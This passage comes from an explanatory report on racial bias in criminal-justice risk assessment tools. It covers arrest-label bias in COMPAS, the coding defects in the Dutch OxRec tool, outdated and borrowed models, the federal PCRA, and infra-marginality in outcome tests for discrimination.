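| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 77% | 67% |

In each case one error gap stays the same and the other widens. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the two gaps cannot both shrink. The gap in false positive rates would narrow only if fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists were rated high risk, and the gap in false negative rates only if more than 52% were. Equal rates of offending would therefore not remove the disparity ProPublica reported, and in most scenarios would make it larger.

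The two cases above also weaken Northpointe's defence, which rested on a high rating being about equally reliable for both groups. In both cases, a high rating is correct more often for white than for Black defendants. The ranking measure, AUC, becomes almost uninformative. It was about 0.69 for both groups on the recorded data, but with α at 0.12 the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, hardly better than chance, to 0.84.

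Calibration can fail at lower levels of bias. With α at 0.04, or about 100 hidden recidivists, it could fail the kind of regression test that Flores and colleagues used if those recidivists were concentrated at certain scores. With α at 0.07, it could fail however the hidden recidivists were distributed across scores. At that level, the police would have missed about 15% of white reoffenders and no Black ones.

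A second test compares re-arrest rates at each of the ten scores separately. COMPAS passed it comfortably on the recorded data, but 20 hidden recidivists would be enough to make it fail if they had all scored 8. With a limit on how many could share a score, 30 would be enough, spread over scores 6 to 8.

These are worst cases because the team placed the hidden recidivists where they would distort the results most. Miscalibration can also be statistically significant without being large. The 2020 paper used recorded rates that match ProPublica's uncorrected file, so repeating the analysis on Barenstein's corrected data would change the exact thresholds.

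By the same reasoning, a tool that looks biased may not be. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its own risk tool seemed to overestimate risk for white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues could not get that tool, so they built one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It also seemed to overestimate risk for white offenders, who had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score. An α of 0.03 could account for this gap. Police would have to miss only 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total. If α were above 0.13, the tool might actually underestimate risk for white offenders.

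The obvious correction would be to lower white offenders' scores, which would widen the racial gap in outcomes. Pennsylvania could end up widening that gap to fix an error that exists only in the arrest data.

None of these calculations estimates the real value of α. For drug offences it is probably above zero, in line with the surveys Zilka and colleagues used. According to the 2020 paper, Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for such offences, although white people are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. For other offences α could be close to zero, or negative, which would mean police miss more Black reoffenders than white ones.

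### Why an accurate input can make the score worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that extra information cannot hurt, since the model will ignore whatever does not help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose work on leaving out neighbourhood came up as a repair for biased records, proved when this theory fails. They compared the error of a model with an additional input to the error of a model without it, when both predict arrest but the aim is to predict offending:

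change in error from adding the input = V − 2C

V is the variation in arrests that the input explains beyond the other inputs, and is never negative. C is the covariance between the fuller model's predictions and actual offending among people who are alike on the other inputs. C is positive if, among these people, those with higher predictions tend to offend more.

If arrest were a perfect measure of offending, C would equal V, and adding the input would reduce the error by V. Developers have this case in mind. The conclusion also holds if arrests differ from offending only by independent random noise. But if C is zero or negative, adding any input that changes the predictions increases the error.

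The team derived a simpler rule for a single input that enters the model linearly. Developers should leave the input out if, among people who match on everything else, it goes with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse, or if it has no relationship with offending. Developers can check only the part about arrests, because court data do not record offending.

Neighbourhood can meet this condition even when every address is correct. Among people with the same arrest record, those from a heavily policed area have probably offended less. This difference in offending shrinks over time, while the heavy policing continues, so they are more likely than the others to have a new arrest even though they are less likely to commit a new offence.

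In the example of groups A and B, the model could not tell the groups apart without the address. The riskier half of each group would score 24% and the safer half 8%. These scores would still be far below the true rates of reoffending, since most offences in the example never lead to arrest, but they would rank people correctly. They would also fail a calibration test against re-arrest, so an agency that relied on such tests would probably put the address back. In practice, removing a single input may achieve less, because others, such as employment or prior arrests, can also indicate where a person lives.

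### Predicting only violent arrests

The usual remedy is to predict only arrests for violence. Its supporters cite three main pieces of evidence. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Several studies of violent crimes known to the police found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Officers also have less discretion over a violent crime than over a drug offence. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* similarly interprets the survey evidence as a sign that higher arrest rates among people of colour for certain violent crimes correspond to higher rates of offending.

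Even if arrests match offending on average, that average could hide large differences. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues looked for them in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.48 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated the share that led to an arrest.

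| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, and the gap was wide for robbery and assault. Much of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down Tennessee's overall arrest rate for Black offenders.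 Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

When the team compared offenders within the same state, the average gap fell to 6 percentage points for both kinds of assault and 11 for robbery. For murder and rape it was about 2. Some of the gap for assault and robbery remained even within single police agencies. In South Carolina, unlike Tennessee and Michigan, the gap was large both in the main cities and in the areas around them.

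Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. First, police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. Because most violence is between people of the same race, this would mean fewer arrests of Black offenders. In support of this, arrest rates for interracial crimes were within 2 percentage points of each other for every offence except robbery. Second, communities with a history of heavy policing and police misconduct may distrust the police and be less willing to help investigators, who often need a victim or witness to identify the suspect. The records contain little information about cooperation, but cases that police closed because the victim would not cooperate were equally common across racial groups.

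Both explanations can be true, and differences in how agencies record crimes or in when the law requires an arrest may also contribute. If distrust is part of the cause, heavy policing of minor offences could both inflate Black residents' drug arrests and reduce arrests for violence against them.

The team also ran the kind of regression used in earlier studies, which estimates the effect of an offender's race on arrest after controlling for the circumstances of the crime. White offenders again appeared more likely to be arrested for robbery and, very slightly, for assault. But when the team reweighted the data towards different kinds of incident, the estimate changed in size and sometimes in direction. It was generally positive when the victim was white, and weaker or negative when the victim was Black. If the model were correctly specified, the estimate would stay about the same. The team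 therefore warns against reading it as the effect of race, and the same warning applies to the earlier studies used to support violent arrest as a measure of offending.

These findings mean that label bias can make a risk assessment tool either overstate or understate a group's risk. A model trained on re-arrests for violence across Tennessee would tend to understate the risk of people in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. It would also understate the risk of sex offenders, because rape leads to arrest less than half as often as aggravated assault does. Adjusting the tool to equalise results on re-arrest might make its predictions of reoffending worse.

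All the arrest rates above leave out crimes that nobody reported. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) accounted for these crimes by using a national survey of victims to estimate how often each kind of violent crime is reported to the police. About half of all violent crimes are reported, and about one in five leads to an arrest. After adjusting for unreported crimes and the circumstances of each incident, they found only small racial differences in the likelihood of arrest, except that white offenders were still more likely to be arrested for robbery. The average racial bias in the violence label may therefore be modest, even though the label misses most violent offences.

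Self-report data, however, suggest that even violent arrests overstate Black subjects' offending relative to that of white subjects. *Racial Bias in Criminal Records* (Grunwald, 2024) used data from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed serious young offenders in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, and asked them about their offences. Black subjects had committed an estimated 30% fewer violent offences, 53% fewer property offences, 23% fewer drug offences and 56% fewer drink- or drug-driving offences than white subjects with the same number of arrests.

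It is unclear which result a court should rely on. The police records cover millions of incidents, but researchers cannot use them to track a person from one offence to the next. Grunwald's data track individuals, but those people were young, had serious records and came from two places. Two earlier analyses of the same study found no racial disparity in arrests. At a minimum, predicting violent arrest reduces one source of bias, officers' discretion over minor offences, but does not make the label neutral.

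### Choosing among imperfect labels

Health care researchers have been able to replace a biased label, medical spending, with a more direct measure of illness. Criminal justice has no such measure of offending, so every available label is a compromise.

| Label | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | Many cases to learn from, soon after release | Depends on patrols and officers' discretion, above all for drugs and driving, and includes wrongful arrests |
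| Violent re-arrest | Leaves officers less discretion and concerns the harm that courts most want to prevent | Few cases to learn from, and arrest rates that vary widely by city and offence |
| Conviction | Removes many arrests that the evidence did not support | Misses every offence that did not lead to arrest, adds the decisions of prosecutors and courts, and takes longer |
| Self-report | Includes offences that the police never discovered | Depends on honest answers, usually from small samples of young people |

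Some tools, including the British OGRS3 scale, predict conviction instead of arrest. This does not by itself correct for unequal arrests, though it may seem the more careful choice. If 60% of arrests lead to conviction in both groups of the earlier example, their reconviction rates are 12% and 7.2%, and group A still looks two-thirds riskier. The rates would be equal only if a lower conviction rate for group A happened to offset its higher arrest rate exactly, for example if 45% of group A's arrests led to conviction and 75% of group B's did.

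There is also no good reason to expect the courts to offset the police in this way. *Perpetuating Disadvantage*, a University of Maryland dissertation, used a national youth survey to compare young people's legal outcomes after accounting for their self-reported delinquency. It found mixed evidence of racial and ethnic disadvantage in arrest, conviction and incarceration.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, places more confidence in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missing a court date or breaking parole conditions. Courts record missed dates themselves, so police patrols hardly affect that label. It suits a judge who wants to know who will return to court, but it is little help in predicting who will hurt someone. A tool that combined the two outcomes in one score would reintroduce the problem with arrests.

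Self-reports of offending come closest to what courts want to know, but a tool used in court could not rely on them if defendants knew that admitting an offence could count against them. Grunwald found relatively little sign that racial groups in the Pathways study differed in how honestly they answered, except possibly about drug trafficking, but those answers were given for research and did not decide anyone's release.

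A county could still use self-reports of offending to check a tool. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot afford to collect the true outcome for everyone collect it for a small subset, even one too small to train a model. The county could survey some of the people it had released, without sharing their answers with the court, and see whether Black and white people with the same score reported new offences at the same rate. This would give it some evidence about α in its own population, which neither the Broward nor the Pennsylvania data could provide.

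## Outdated data, borrowed models and software errors

A tool's weights describe how inputs and outcomes were related among the people in the original data. An agency that uses the tool in another country, or many years later, assumes that this relationship still holds and that its own software calculates the score as the developers intended. Both assumptions were wrong for one tool used in the Netherlands.

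OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 for their reports to prosecutors and judges. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), which concluded that the probation service had never applied OxRec correctly.

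### Three defects in the code

The Dutch version of OxRec has 13 inputs, including age, sex, previous violence, work and drug use. It adds up a weight for each answer and converts the sum into a probability, using one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high.

The Inspectorate examined the program code and found three defects, all present since 2018:

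1. The software had the two formulas the wrong way round. It therefore overstated the risk of people who were not in prison and understated the risk of prisoners.
2. It classed prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, these people then got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two errors cancelled out.
3. The weight for drug misuse in the general score was 0.512 instead of 0.571. This error was small, and on its own would turn an estimate of 50% into about 48%, but that is enough to move someone from high to medium risk.

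To estimate the overall effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated each score twice, once with the developers' formula and once as the probation software did it. For reoffending of any kind, the software's estimate was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. In the rest it was too high, by an average of 6.2 points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller, because the two formulas differ less there. Many errors left the person in the same risk category, but not all:

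| | Intended category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The share in the wrong category was therefore about 21% for any reoffending and 6% for violence. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the overall share at approximately a quarter of recommendations. The 21% figure is safer because it comes from the calculation itself. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the junior justice minister also used 21% when a member of parliament asked about "a quarter".

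The 21% is a share of simulated combinations of answers, with rare combinations given the same weight as common ones, so the share among actual suspects and offenders could be higher or lower. The simulation also compared results with the developers' formula, not with what people went on to do. That formula includes migration background and severe mental illness, which the Dutch version leaves out. Part of the 21% therefore comes from the probation service's decision to omit migration background to avoid direct discrimination.

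### A Swedish prison model for Dutch suspects

OxRec's weights came from Swedish prisoners, a problem that correct code would not have solved. The Dutch service also scores people serving sentences outside prison and suspects whom no court has convicted. Before adopting OxRec, it asked the developers to test the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish one but reoffended less, and OxRec greatly overestimated the Dutch group's risk. The tool was also less accurate at ranking people by risk, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

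In response, the developers recalibrated the tool by lowering everyone's estimate by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights. This corrects the average estimate but can leave the estimates for particular groups badly wrong. In a hypothetical example, half of a population uses drugs. The borrowed model gives drug users a 60% chance of reoffending and everyone else 40%, but in the new country 30% of each group reoffends.

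| | Borrowed model | After recalibration (× 0.6) | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug users | 60% | 36% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The average is now right, but OxRec's 30% cut-off classes drug users as medium risk and the others as low risk, although the two groups behave identically. If one ethnic group has more recorded drug use than another, it will have more people whose risk the model overstates. Correcting this requires refitting the model, which means estimating all the weights again from local data.

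The Dutch service had also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs from those in the Swedish data. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children. The weight for employment was therefore applied to people who would not have counted as employed in the Swedish data.

Its handling of the two missing inputs caused further errors. The software gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. It also assumed that nobody had a severe mental illness, so people who did, such as those with psychosis, got scores that were too low. Filling in an average can work when researchers assess a whole population, but it gives wrong answers for individuals. Refitting the model without the two inputs would have let the remaining weights adjust.

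Borrowed models can also cause problems even when their code is correct. The Inspectorate found no coding defects in three other tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Their developers relied mainly on North American data, some dating from 1957, and nobody had tested two of the three on a Dutch population. Researchers had tested the third, STATIC-99R, on Dutch data from 1995 to 2002. They found it ranked men fairly well, but did not check whether its risk categories matched actual rates of reoffending.

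### The 2020 warning and the pause

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, warned that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling through its neighbourhood score, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity, and the minister said that the score reflected socio-economic status. Neither explained why a measure of socio-economic status could not also indicate ethnicity.

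The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use such inputs only if it can show, among other things, that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had never compared OxRec with and without these inputs. In its defence, it had argued that the neighbourhood score changed probabilities by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, any ethnic disparity from that score is probably small, but the service would also struggle to show that the tool needs it. The effect of income is unknown.

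The Inspectorate concluded that using the two inputs without meeting these conditions was unlawful, and that the service had done nothing since 2020 to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service's director, Jessica Westerik, disputed part of this, saying that the service had taken the warning very seriously and that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. But the guidelines require more than relevance to reoffending.

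The Inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), described the stop as a pause. Staff would keep assessing risk with a structured questionnaire and checks by colleagues. Before restarting OxRec, the service would verify all the software and investigate the two disputed inputs. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the junior minister added that the service would remove inputs only if they led to unjustified discrimination. The entry in the government's algorithm register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* (Algorithm Register, 2026),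 lists the tool as "in development" and reports that a new Dutch validation is under way.

Nobody has measured whether OxRec scored people with a migration background higher than others with the same chance of reoffending. The case therefore shows a risk of ethnic disparity rather than a measured disparity like the one in Broward County. It is also unclear whether the coding errors raised or lowered scores overall for people with a migration background. The swap raised scores outside prison and lowered them inside, so its effect on this group depended partly on how many of them were in prison.

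The effect on advice and sentences is also unknown. The Inspectorate did not study it, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid considers it impossible to reconstruct, because a probation officer always made the final judgement. That judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but nobody knows how often it would have matched without the tool. The junior minister knew of no one who had demonstrably received a harsher sentence because of the tool, but this is weak reassurance when nobody can trace the effect. If the service has kept the answers that staff entered, it could still run them through the correct formula to find out how many real people would have changed category and which neighbourhoods they lived in.

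### Models that outlive their data

The developers could not tell from their test why OxRec overestimated Dutch offenders' risk, because the country, the period and the kind of offender had all changed at once. Researchers in the United States have studied the effect of time more directly.

*Danger Ahead*, a 2018 law review article by Logan Koepke and David Robinson, describes "zombie predictions," which come from models trained on data from before a bail reform and used after it. If a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings and fewer of them miss court, a model trained on the old cases will still predict the old rate. It will therefore overstate the risk of the people the reform has helped, and judges may detain defendants they could safely release. The article argues that such models must overstate risk if a reform works, but it does not measure how far off any particular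 tool is.

Erika Montana, Daniel Nagin, Roland Neil and Robert Sampson measured a related effect in a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, using a long-running study of children from Chicago. They trained models on people born earlier to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born later. The models overpredicted arrest for the later group, whichever type of model or inputs they used. Society had changed, so young people in the later group were less likely to be arrested than people born earlier with the same characteristics.

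The overprediction appeared in every racial group, and the team treats it as a source of inequality distinct from racial bias. It can still add to a racial gap when an agency applies a fixed cut-off. If an old model overstates everyone's risk by half, a 30% cut-off will include people whose true risk is only 20%. A group with more members whose true risk is between 20% and 30% will then have more people wrongly rated high risk.

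### When a tool fits one group worse than another

A tool can also be accurate for most of a county's defendants but inaccurate for a minority group. Hamilton tested this in *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) by comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else in the Broward County data. Of the defendants COMPAS rated high risk, 57% of Hispanic defendants were arrested again within two years, compared with 75% of the others. For Hispanic defendants, a high rating indicated little more risk than a medium one, since the difference in re-arrest rates was not statistically significant.

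Flores and colleagues had found that Black and white defendants in the high band were re-arrested at nearly equal rates, so combining them in the comparison group does not explain the gap. A high rating corresponded to a different re-arrest rate only for Hispanic defendants, whom most of the COMPAS debate left out.

A regression confirmed that each extra point on the general scale went with a smaller rise in re-arrest for Hispanic defendants than for others. On the violence scale, COMPAS overstated their risk more generally, although that result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Both patterns remained after controls for age, gender and prior record. Probably because of small numbers, the violence figures are erratic, with no violent re-arrests among Hispanic defendants who scored 7 or 10. Hamilton also used ProPublica's data, so the follow-up error that Barenstein identified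 probably inflated the re-arrest rates.

ProPublica's approach would have missed the problem. Among defendants with no new arrest, Hispanic defendants had lower average scores than others, so by that comparison the tool seems to favour them. Hispanic defendants had lower scores overall, partly because they had fewer prior offences, and they were also re-arrested at lower rates.

Hamilton thinks cultural differences are the likely cause. Developers have often built tools on mostly white samples, and these tools may miss factors that matter more in other groups, such as the role of family. The Broward data are not enough to test this explanation, or to rule out that police arrest Hispanic reoffenders less often. But the result shows that a tool can pass a comparison of Black and white defendants and still fail for a third group.

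Two courts have ruled on agencies' use of tools they had not tested on the people being scored. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing even though nobody had validated it on a Wisconsin population. It required written warnings about the tool's limits. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for an Indigenous prisoner who objected to a different tool, because no one had shown that it was free of cultural bias when used on Indigenous people.

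### Local validation, refitting and code checks

The remedy begins with local validation. The agency scores past cases with known outcomes, using the tool exactly as staff do, and compares predictions with outcomes for each group. Recalibration may be enough if the estimates are wrong by a similar proportion throughout, but if they are wrong only for some groups, the agency needs to refit the weights or drop the tool. It also has to repeat the validation because data go out of date. The Dutch data used to recalibrate OxRec, for example, were already more than a decade old when the Inspectorate investigated.

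Results from one place may not hold in another, even for a tool designed to work everywhere. The developers of the PSA, the pretrial tool with a published formula, used data on about 750,000 defendants from 300 jurisdictions and promote it for use across the country. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, designed a test of its new-arrest scale on more than 200,000 defendants from two places, one in Illinois where most were Black and one in Kentucky where most were white. Comparing two places helps distinguish problems with the tool from local ones, which a study of Broward County alone cannot do. A racial difference in accuracy that appears in both places suggests that the tool is responsible, while a difference in only one suggests that the cause is local policing, courts or record-keeping.

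The developers' validation of OxRec could not have caught the swapped formulas, because the defects were in software that the probation service built. Running a few invented cases through that software and comparing the results with the published formula would have exposed the swap before the first real report. The Inspectorate recommended such checks after every change to a tool, along with regular validation and retraining.

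Refitting also needs enough local cases. A small county may have too few Hispanic defendants, or too few violent offences, to estimate reliable weights, and may do better with a larger regional sample. But more data will not make re-arrest a better measure of reoffending. A model refitted to local re-arrests will reproduce any differential enforcement there more closely than a borrowed model would, and will score better in local validation as a result.

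## Different reoffending rates and a single cut-off

Suppose a county has fixed every fault described so far, so that its records are accurate, its label captures every new offence, and its tool gives each person the correct probability of reoffending. If a larger share of one group is still high risk, for whatever reason, the tool will rate a larger share of that group as high risk. Its error rates will usually differ between the groups too.

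### Correct scores, unequal errors

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 100 people each. Everyone's true risk of reoffending is either 20% or 60%, the tool scores everyone correctly, and the county treats anyone above 50% as high risk. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have a 60% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high (60% risk) | 50 | 25 |
| – of whom reoffend | 30 | 15 |
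| – of whom do not | 20 | 10 |
| Rated low (20% risk) | 50 | 75 |
| – of whom reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| – of whom do not | 40 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 15 of 30 = 50% |

In each group, 60% of the people who receive a high rating reoffend, so the rating means the same for both. But group A's false positive rate is more than twice group B's, and its false negative rate is half of group B's. ProPublica found a similar pattern in Broward County, where Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate than white defendants.

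The gap arises because a person with a 60% risk of reoffending has a 40% chance of not reoffending, and then counts as a false positive. Group A has twice as many people at this risk as group B and fewer low-risk people, so false positives make up a larger share of its non-reoffenders. People with the same risk received the same rating, regardless of group.

A higher base rate does not always bring a higher false positive rate. Suppose the tool lost the input that distinguishes the two halves of group A. All 100 people would then score 40%, the group's average, and the scores would still be calibrated. Nobody in group A would be above the cut-off, so its false positive rate would fall to zero and its false negative rate would rise to 100%, although its members behaved as before. Error rates depend on both the average score and how the scores are spread around the cut-off. *Algorithmic decision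 making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates this with two simulated groups that have the same average risk. The group with more high-risk people has more detentions and a higher false positive rate.

A moderate difference in recorded risk factors can also lead to a large difference in false positive rates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that Black defendants in the COMPAS data had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants on average (3.54 against 1.96). Their false positive rate for predicted violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). The paper offers this as an illustration and does not establish whether the extra risk factors came from more offending or more policing.

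### Infra-marginality

Researchers ran into the same problem earlier, when they tested police officers and lenders for discrimination. A common method, which the economist Gary Becker introduced, compares how often decisions succeed for each group. For example, if searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, an analyst may conclude that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

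Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers only 50%, so the test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers. This problem is called infra-marginality, and it arises because success rates average over everyone above the cut-off (the margin), including people far above it.

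The same figures can fit opposite kinds of bias. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These numbers could result from searching red drivers at 30% suspicion and blue drivers at 35%, which is harsher on red drivers. They could also result from cut-offs of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which is harsher on blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a test that estimates the cut-offs and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the simpler test misleading in practice.

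*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) applies this reasoning to algorithms and argues that differences in error rates reflect the spread of risk in each group more than the quality of the decisions. Researchers who study traffic stops cannot see the level of suspicion at which an officer decides to search, but an agency can publish its tool's cut-off so that anyone can check that it is the same for everyone.

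A single cut-off treats groups equally, however, only if scores mean the same for each group. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical defence of unequal false positive rates, makes this point about miscalibrated scores. If a tool overstates Black defendants' risk, using one cut-off has the same effect as detaining Black defendants at an accurate score of 6 or above but white defendants only at 8 or above. The paper describes this as unfair whatever the base rates are, but it does not support lowering the cut-off for one group merely because different base rates produce different false positive rates.

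The argument is convincing for the hypothetical county, where the scores are true risks. A real tool estimates the risk of a recorded outcome, usually re-arrest. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, a single cut-off can be stricter on that group. Whether the argument works for a real tool therefore depends on how far the recorded differences reflect behaviour rather than policing.

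### A federal tool with similar calibration and different scores

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, examined these differences in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Federal probation officers complete the PCRA when a person begins supervision and use it to decide who needs the most intensive supervision and services. It has 15 items and a maximum score of 18. Criminal history accounts for up to half of the points, and the rest come from employment and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes.

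The study began with 48,475 eligible people. Black offenders in this group were younger and more often male than white offenders, and both characteristics are associated with more reoffending. To separate race from these differences, the researchers randomly matched each Black offender with a white offender of the same age, sex and type of offence. They followed the resulting 16,537 pairs for at least a year.

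| PCRA band | Any new arrest, Black | Any new arrest, white | New violent arrest, Black | New violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

Re-arrest rates within each risk band were similar across racial groups. Adding race to the score did not significantly improve predictions of whether a person would be re-arrested for any offense. It slightly improved predictions of violent arrest, because the PCRA modestly overestimated that risk for white offenders.

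After matching, average scores still differed, at 7.37 for Black offenders and 6.23 for white offenders. This gap of about 1.1 points is fairly small, and the two distributions overlapped by 86.5%. But a probation office would see the larger gap that existed before matching, when the averages were 7.65 and 5.79, about 1.9 points apart.

Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap in the matched sample and 73% before matching. Employment and education made up most of the rest. The number of prior arrests, one of the items that policing affects most directly, contributed more than a quarter of the matched gap on its own.

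Skeem and Lowenkamp reject some critics' claim that criminal history is a proxy for race, because criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did. In their analysis, criminal history accounted statistically for 76% of the association between race and a new violent arrest. This is good evidence that the PCRA does more than detect race, but it does not explain why Black offenders had longer records. Uneven policing could have produced both the longer records and the new arrests.

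The researchers rejected this objection for three reasons. Criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for both groups. The other items, such as employment and substance abuse, improved the prediction. Other studies have found that similar tools predict both self-reported offending and arrests.

These findings show that the scores contain real information about offending, but not that a given record represents the same amount of offending in each group. The first two reasons still rely on new arrests as the outcome. Predicting self-reported offences is stronger evidence, but a tool can predict them within each group and still overstate one group's risk relative to the other's. Grunwald's comparison of arrests with self-reports, for example, found less offending per arrest among Black subjects. The PCRA sample also calls for some caution because 47% of its members had been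 under sentence for drug offences, for which police have wide discretion.

### What lies behind the recorded differences

In 2017 the arrest rate for Black people in the United States was at least twice the rate for white people for every type of crime except drink-driving, liquor law violations and drunkenness, and about seven times as high for murder and robbery. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, calculated these figures for *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). She argues that such gaps can come from unequal enforcement, different rates of offending, or both, and that people on each side of the debate often assume one explanation without saying so.

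The main evidence for real differences in serious violence comes from victims, who can often describe an offender the police never caught. *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons* (Beck and Blumstein, 2017) compared victims' descriptions of offenders in the national crime survey with arrests in 2010.

| Offence | Black share of offenders, according to victims | Black share of adults arrested |
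|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 33.8% | 30.7% |
| Robbery | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Aggravated assault | 32.5% | 32.4% |
| Simple assault | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| All of these | 33.0% | 31.9% |

Black people make up about 13% of the US population, so both sources show them as over-represented among violent offenders, and by similar amounts. Biased arrests cannot easily explain what victims told interviewers. But the comparison is limited because it relies on the race that victims perceived, leaves out murder, and required assumptions about attacks by several people. A national match can also hide the large differences in arrest rates between cities that Fogliato and colleagues found.

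Beck and Blumstein also estimated how much of the racial difference in imprisonment was already present at arrest. Their measure, which they call accountability, is a ratio:

accountability = (Black arrest rate ÷ white arrest rate) ÷ (Black imprisonment rate ÷ white imprisonment rate)

A value of 100% means that the racial difference in prison is no larger than the difference in arrests. The figure was 104% for murder in 2011 and 54% for drug offences, where Black people made up 33% of the Black and white people arrested but 48% of those in prison. Across all offences, it was between 70% and 75%.

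This does not mean that different rates of offending explain 70% to 75% of the disparity, because the ratio starts from arrests and so includes any bias in who gets arrested. The victim survey supports treating arrests as a measure of offending for violent crimes, but there is no equivalent survey for drug or weapons offences. For these, Beck and Blumstein acknowledge that patrol patterns and racial profiling can affect arrests. They also note that arrests for minor offences add up to a prior record, which can later lead to a prison sentence for a different offence.

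The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for these less serious offences. Besides the surveys of drug use, it includes federal investigations of police departments. In Ferguson, Missouri, the US Justice Department found large racial disparities in traffic stops, citations and arrests, and concluded that they came partly from intentional discrimination. In Baltimore, it found that crime rates could not explain the disparities in stops, searches and arrests.

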